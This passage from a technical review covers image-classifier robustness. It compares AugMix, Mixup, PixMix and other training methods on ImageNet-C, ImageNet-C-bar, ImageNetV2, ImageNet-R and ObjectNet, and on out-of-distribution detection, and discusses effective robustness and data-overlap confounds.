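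Hendrycks and colleagues attribute PixMix's success to the structural complexity of the pictures it mixes in. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, the error on corrupted images was 30.5% with the usual pictures and 34.5% with ordinary photographs. But plasma noise is itself a kind of fractal, so part of PixMix's large improvement on ImageNet-C-bar may come from another accidental overlap, even though that test set is unlike AugMix's distortions.

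### Corruption robustness in 2025 and 2026

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports accuracies on small images of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, and claims all three as the state of the art. The method adds pictures from an image generator to the training set and redraws some of them in the style of paintings. This makes the pictures less like real photographs by the standard measure, but it improves the classifiers trained on them.

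On full ImageNet, Yang and colleagues' results show how much ordinary training has improved. Their modern recipe trains ResNet-50 for 600 epochs instead of 90 and combines Mixup, CutMix, random distortions and several other techniques. They also tested ConvNeXt-base, a larger and more recent network. Their own method, Suppress and Diversify (S&D), works on the filters in the first stage of the network early in training. It keeps those whose outputs change least when the image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the ones it keeps. These are the results in per cent:

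| Network and training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe and S&D | 79.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe and S&D | 82.9 | 50.7 | 50.1 |

The modern recipe lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar, so it helps on the newer benchmark as well as the older one. The recipe changes many things at once, and the table doesn't show which of them is responsible. Part of the drop comes from higher overall accuracy, since clean accuracy rises by 5 points.

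The S&D results show why the second test set is still useful. S&D lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C for all 11 combinations of network and training in the main comparison, but on ImageNet-C-bar the mCE rose slightly for four of them. With the AugMix network, for example, the mCE fell from 72.8% to 68.1% on ImageNet-C and rose from 74.8% to 75.4% on ImageNet-C-bar. S&D uses corrupted images to select its filters, so its results could also depend on how closely those corruptions resemble the test corruptions. Yang and colleagues report that S&D helps whichever transformations it uses to select the filters.

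All these comparisons rely on the assumption that the corruptions are absent from the training data. That assumption is doubtful for models trained on very large web collections, which are bound to contain many blurred, dark or heavily compressed photographs. ImageNet-C would partly test these models on familiar conditions. Photographs covered with concentric waves are presumably much rarer online, so ImageNet-C-bar may be less familiar.

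Mintun and colleagues checked the difficulty of their test set with five networks, including a ResNeXt-101 first trained on a huge collection of social-media photographs, with hashtags as rough labels. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, about 20 and 18.5 percentage points below the standard ResNet-50. The web photographs may therefore have helped almost as much with the unusual corruptions as with the common ones. But the ResNeXt-101 is also much larger than ResNet-50, so measuring the effect of the photographs would require training the same network on ImageNet alone and testing it on both sets. The network also dates from well before today's web-trained models.

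## Whether the gains carry over to newly collected photographs

ImageNet-C-bar tests classifiers on unfamiliar corruptions, but its pictures are altered copies of ImageNet validation photographs. In use, classifiers will mostly process new, unaltered photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) studied whether robustness to alterations helps with such photographs, using 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions.

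Synthetic distribution shifts include corrupted photographs, stylised photographs and adversarial examples (images with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors). Natural shifts use only unmodified images. They include ImageNetV2, for which another team repeated the collection of ImageNet's test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

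Of the classifiers, 78 had ordinary ImageNet training, 86 used some method meant to increase robustness, such as AugMix, and 30 had trained on much more data. (These add up to 194, and the main text does not account for the other ten.)

### Effective robustness

As with corrupted photographs, a training method can raise accuracy on ImageNetV2 just by raising accuracy in general. Comparing how much accuracy each model loses between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 does not remove this effect, because the loss shrinks as ImageNet accuracy rises. A standard ResNet-50 loses about 13 points. For EfficientNet-L2, a much more accurate network, the trend among standard networks predicts a loss of only 8.6 points.

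Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a classifier departs from that trend. They convert accuracies on both test sets to logits, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a straight line through the standard networks. The line gives a baseline β(x), the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect from a standard network with clean accuracy x. The effective robustness of a classifier f is its accuracy on the new photographs minus this baseline:

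ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. In an example from the paper, one classifier falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If standard networks with the same original accuracies got 68% and 81% on the new photographs (invented figures), the first classifier's effective robustness would be 75 − 68 = 7 points and the second's would be 76 − 81 = −5. The second classifier is right slightly more often than the first on the new photographs, but less often than a standard network with the same original accuracy would be.

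A method can have positive effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers accuracy on both test sets but lowers clean accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the plain change in accuracy on the new images when a method is added to a network:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The two measures give opposite results for adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples. One of the natural tests groups neighbouring video frames and scores each classifier on the frame it handles worst. On this test, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness was −8.5 points for ResNet-50. Their predictions changed less from frame to frame than their clean accuracy would suggest, but an ordinary network was still right more often.

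### Little transfer to ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on new photographs. A line fitted to the standard networks explains practically all of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² rounds to 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most networks that use a robustness method lie close to the same line, so their effective robustness is near zero.

Taori and colleagues also checked whether networks that resist corruptions better than expected do better than expected on ImageNetV2 too. The correlation between these two kinds of effective robustness was only 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between resistance to adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

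An average over many corruptions could hide a stronger link between accuracy on a few of them and accuracy on new datasets. Accuracy on brightened or blurred images predicted accuracy on new datasets better than most other synthetic tests did. But networks trained on such images had no substantial effective robustness on the new datasets, so the correlation doesn't show that this training helps.

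Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on more data. These are the values for ImageNetV2, in percentage points:

| Network | Additional training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Photographs from 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt (several versions) | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | 1.1 |
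| ResNet-101 | The same JFT collection | −0.2 |

Even the exceptions are modest, with EfficientNet-L2 losing 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. The last two networks used the same collection but only one benefited, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. They also differ in design and training method.

### ImageNet-R and other kinds of shift

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation. It introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's training images contain few renditions because its organisers told annotators to choose only photographs. The researchers searched for renditions mainly on Flickr, paid workers to pick out the correct pictures, and had graduate students check the results.

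AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.9%, and adding DeepAugment lowered it to 53.2%. AugMix also lowered the error on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, from 7.9% to 7.1%, so some of its gain on ImageNet-R may come from better accuracy in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues report the difference between the two errors but not effective robustness. However, their results include standard networks of two sizes, and a straight line through the logits of these two gives a rough baseline. The last two columns below use that line. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

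| Network or training | Clean accuracy, 200 classes | ImageNet-R accuracy | Expected accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 92.1 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 0 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 93.2 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50, stylised photographs | 91.1 | 41.5 | 32.1 | 9.4 |
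| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 35.7 | 11.1 |

The two standard networks score zero because the baseline is the line drawn through them. A baseline drawn through only two networks could easily be wrong, but Taori and colleagues used many more and report almost the same value for DeepAugment with AugMix (11.2 points).

AugMix alone raises accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points, of which the line predicts 3.7 from its higher clean accuracy. The remaining 1.3 points are uncertain. The line rises nearly five points on ImageNet-R for each point of clean accuracy, so the standard error of the clean accuracy, about 0.26 points, can move the estimate by more than a point. A ResNet-50 with AugMix does about as well as an ordinary ResNet-152 on both test sets. This is useful to someone who can't run the larger network, but it is weak evidence that AugMix helps with renditions in particular.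 The evidence for training on stylised photographs is much stronger, because that training raises accuracy on ImageNet-R while lowering clean accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested three other kinds of shift. For the first, they trained networks on 200,000 street photographs of shops in the United States, Mexico and Canada, taken in 2019 with a new camera system. An older camera or an earlier year made little difference, but the standard network's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7% on shops in France. With AugMix, the error was 26.6% on photographs like those used in training and 55.4% on the French ones. The other augmentations raised the error in France by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and distorting pictures of North American shops does not reproduce those differences.

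The second test used photographs of clothing and changed the size of the garment, how much of it was hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. AugMix raised the average precision score from 77.6 to 80.4 on familiar conditions and from 55.1 to 57.3 on changed ones. The gain was no larger on changed conditions than on familiar ones, and the same was broadly true of the other methods.

The third test set contained 1,000 naturally blurry photographs that the researchers collected from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave the lowest error.

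Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested consistently improves robustness. Augmentation helped with renditions and blur but helped little when the country or viewpoint changed.

### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both find that DeepAugment with AugMix gives substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R, and that augmentation achieves little on some natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues made a weaker claim than that hypothesis. They wrote that there is often little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts, and that particular synthetic changes might still predict behaviour on natural ones.

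The two studies disagree about how useful synthetic benchmarks are. Taori and colleagues argue that average accuracy on corrupted images is a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs, while Hendrycks and colleagues consider ImageNet-C a good stand-in for real conditions. Their choice of datasets probably explains much of the disagreement. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, so its photographs should have much the same textures and sharpness, and a network gains little there from resisting changes in either. Renditions and blurry photographs change texture and fine detail, as many augmentations do. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations help most with corruptions that resemble them. The same could be true of natural shifts, though neither of the first two studies measured resemblance.

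ImageNetV2 may also leave less room for improvement than it appears to. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical bias in how the dataset was built. After correction, the estimated fall in accuracy was only 3.6 points, compared with the original 11 to 14. If the correction is right, an effective robustness of 2 points is a large part of what any method could achieve on ImageNetV2.

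### More data, larger networks and familiar pictures

Of the methods Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more diverse datasets gave effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gain from the additional data was at most about 2 points on ImageNetV2 but up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R.

One explanation is that the additional data contained renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this objection about a network trained on a billion Instagram images, because Instagram has many drawings and toys, which ImageNet excludes. They also tested pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million photographs in 21,000 classes. This lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%, although clean accuracy rose to 93.0%. By the rough baseline above, that is an effective robustness of −3.1 points. Ten times as much data of the usual kind hardly helped, so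 the content of the Instagram images probably mattered more than their number. But the Instagram network also had a different design and a hundred times as much data again, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

Effective robustness does not correct for training on renditions. Its baseline comes from networks trained only on ImageNet, for which renditions are a new kind of image. A network trained on thousands of cartoon dogs will score far above that baseline even if it is no better than the others at classifying kinds of pictures that were absent from its training data.

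How much the objection matters depends on what the test is for. Training on drawings is fine for a classifier that will be used on drawings, but its high score is misleading if taken as evidence that it can handle other, new kinds of pictures. It is a more serious problem if the training data contain the test images themselves. ImageNet-R came mostly from Flickr, so copies of its pictures could easily end up in a collection gathered from the web.

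To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the same network three times, using the same number of web images each time. The first training set would exclude nothing, the second would exclude copies of the test pictures, and the third would exclude all renditions. If accuracy on ImageNet-R fell sharply only with the third set, familiarity with renditions would explain most of the advantage.

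The evidence that larger networks are more robust is also ambiguous. ResNet-152 scores 5.2 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, but it is also more accurate on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues found that changing a network's design added little robustness beyond what the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts. A larger network can therefore be a good choice for new photographs without being unusually robust.

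### Mixup and AugMix on the same datasets

*IPMix* tests both methods on several of these datasets, using the fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks from its ImageNet-C-bar comparison. Converted to accuracies where necessary, the results in per cent are:

| Test set | Standard | Mixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| ObjectNet | 17.3 | 18.4 | 17.6 |
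| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.2 | 24.4 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.0 | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

ImageNet-Sketch consists of line drawings. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified, which is why the scores are so low.

The paper's only label for its ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch figures is "Higher is better", but they are almost certainly top-1 accuracies. The standard network scores 63.3 on ImageNetV2, which is 12.8 points below its clean accuracy and consistent with the drops of 11 to 14 points in earlier tests.

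Mixup and AugMix have nearly the same clean accuracy, so it can't explain their differences on the other datasets. AugMix is 1.6 points ahead on ImageNetV2 and 4.1 points ahead on ImageNet-Sketch, where Mixup hardly improves on standard training. Mixup gains less on ImageNetV2 (0.3 points) than on the original photographs (1.2 points), which suggests that its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is zero or slightly negative.

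On ObjectNet the order reverses, with Mixup 0.8 points ahead. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs for these results. If the test used 18,000 images, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.29 points, and the difference between two networks tested on separate images would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, so the choice of images probably does not explain the whole difference.

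Variation between training runs is the larger worry. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on ObjectNet, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, and 0.8 points would be a little under two standard deviations. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a difference of this size would be quite ordinary. The result therefore shows that this Mixup network did better on ObjectNet than this AugMix network, but not that Mixup training generally does better than AugMix training.

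Mixup is also ahead on ImageNet-A, and CutMix, which also combines two photographs, beats AugMix on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Combining different photographs may help with difficult scenes, but the same trained networks were tested on both datasets, so a lucky Mixup run could have raised both scores. Small improvements can also raise ImageNet-A scores a lot. Taori and colleagues found that, above ResNet-50's level, each additional point of clean accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

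Some of the other figures are odd. Cutout's value for ImageNet-Sketch is 58.4, while the next-highest value for any method is 31.1. Cutout has the same value for ImageNet-C-bar in the neighbouring table, so this is probably a copying error. The ImageNet-R results are also hard to reconcile with the others. ImageNet-R includes most of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings for its 200 classes, yet AugMix leads Mixup by only 0.6 points on ImageNet-R. AugMix's gain over standard training is 2.2 points, less than half the 5.0 points Hendrycks and colleagues measured. Fine-tuning a pretrained network instead of training it from scratch could explain some of this.

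On ImageNet-R, Mixup and AugMix differ far more in calibration than in accuracy. The RMS calibration error was 19.9% for standard training, 41.7% for Mixup and 13.1% for AugMix. Mixup halved the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C, so its benefit on corrupted photographs does not seem to extend to renditions.

### Detecting pictures from outside the known classes

Every test so far has used pictures of classes the classifier was trained on. If an ImageNet classifier receives a picture of an object outside its 1,000 classes, any class it predicts is wrong. It should reject the picture, which requires a detector. A detector computes a score from the network's outputs or internal values and rejects pictures with low scores. The simplest detector uses the probability of the top class as the score.

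*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. It combined each network with 21 detectors and tested them on eight sets of pictures from outside the ImageNet classes, ranging from similar-looking objects to handwritten digits. Only the training method varied, so the study isolates its effect but cannot show the effect of more data or larger networks.

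One of their measures is the AUROC, the probability that a random picture from a known class gets a higher score than a random picture from an unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The other is the share of unknown pictures that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of the known ones. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unknown pictures accepted |
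|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 | 42.3 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 | 40.8 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 2.9 | 88.1 | 45.9 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 | 52.9 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 | 58.9 |

The ordinary network comes from a series of adversarially trained networks and was trained with an attack strength of zero. RegMixup adds the Mixup loss to ordinary training on clean photographs.

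AugMix and Mixup have nearly the same clean accuracy, but the share of unknown pictures that detectors accept is 12 percentage points higher with the Mixup network. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including Mixup and CutMix, narrows the range of a network's highest scores and compresses its internal features, so known and unknown pictures overlap more. For example, an ordinary network might give known objects a top probability of about 95% and unknown ones about 60%. If Mixup lowered these to 75% and 55%, a threshold would separate the two groups less well. RegMixup's better results fit this explanation, since it also trains on clean photographs with unmixed labels.

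Classifying images accurately under distribution shift and detecting images that belong to none of the classes are different abilities. A classifier should label a drawing of a dog "dog" despite the unfamiliar style, but it should use unfamiliar features to detect an animal outside its classes. A network that learned to ignore unfamiliar features too readily could do well on the first task and badly on the second. In the *IPMix* results, Mixup beat standard training on every dataset in the accuracy table but did not improve detection on ImageNet-O, where standard training scored 16.2, Mixup 16.1 and AugMix 17.4 (higher is better).

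Higher clean accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection either. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improved with accuracy among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, many of them adversarially trained (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among more accurate networks, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08).

The match between detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the detector or the network did alone. Mixup's average disadvantage may therefore not hold for every detector. For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances between internal features or on statistics of those features, because these depend less on the network's confidence.
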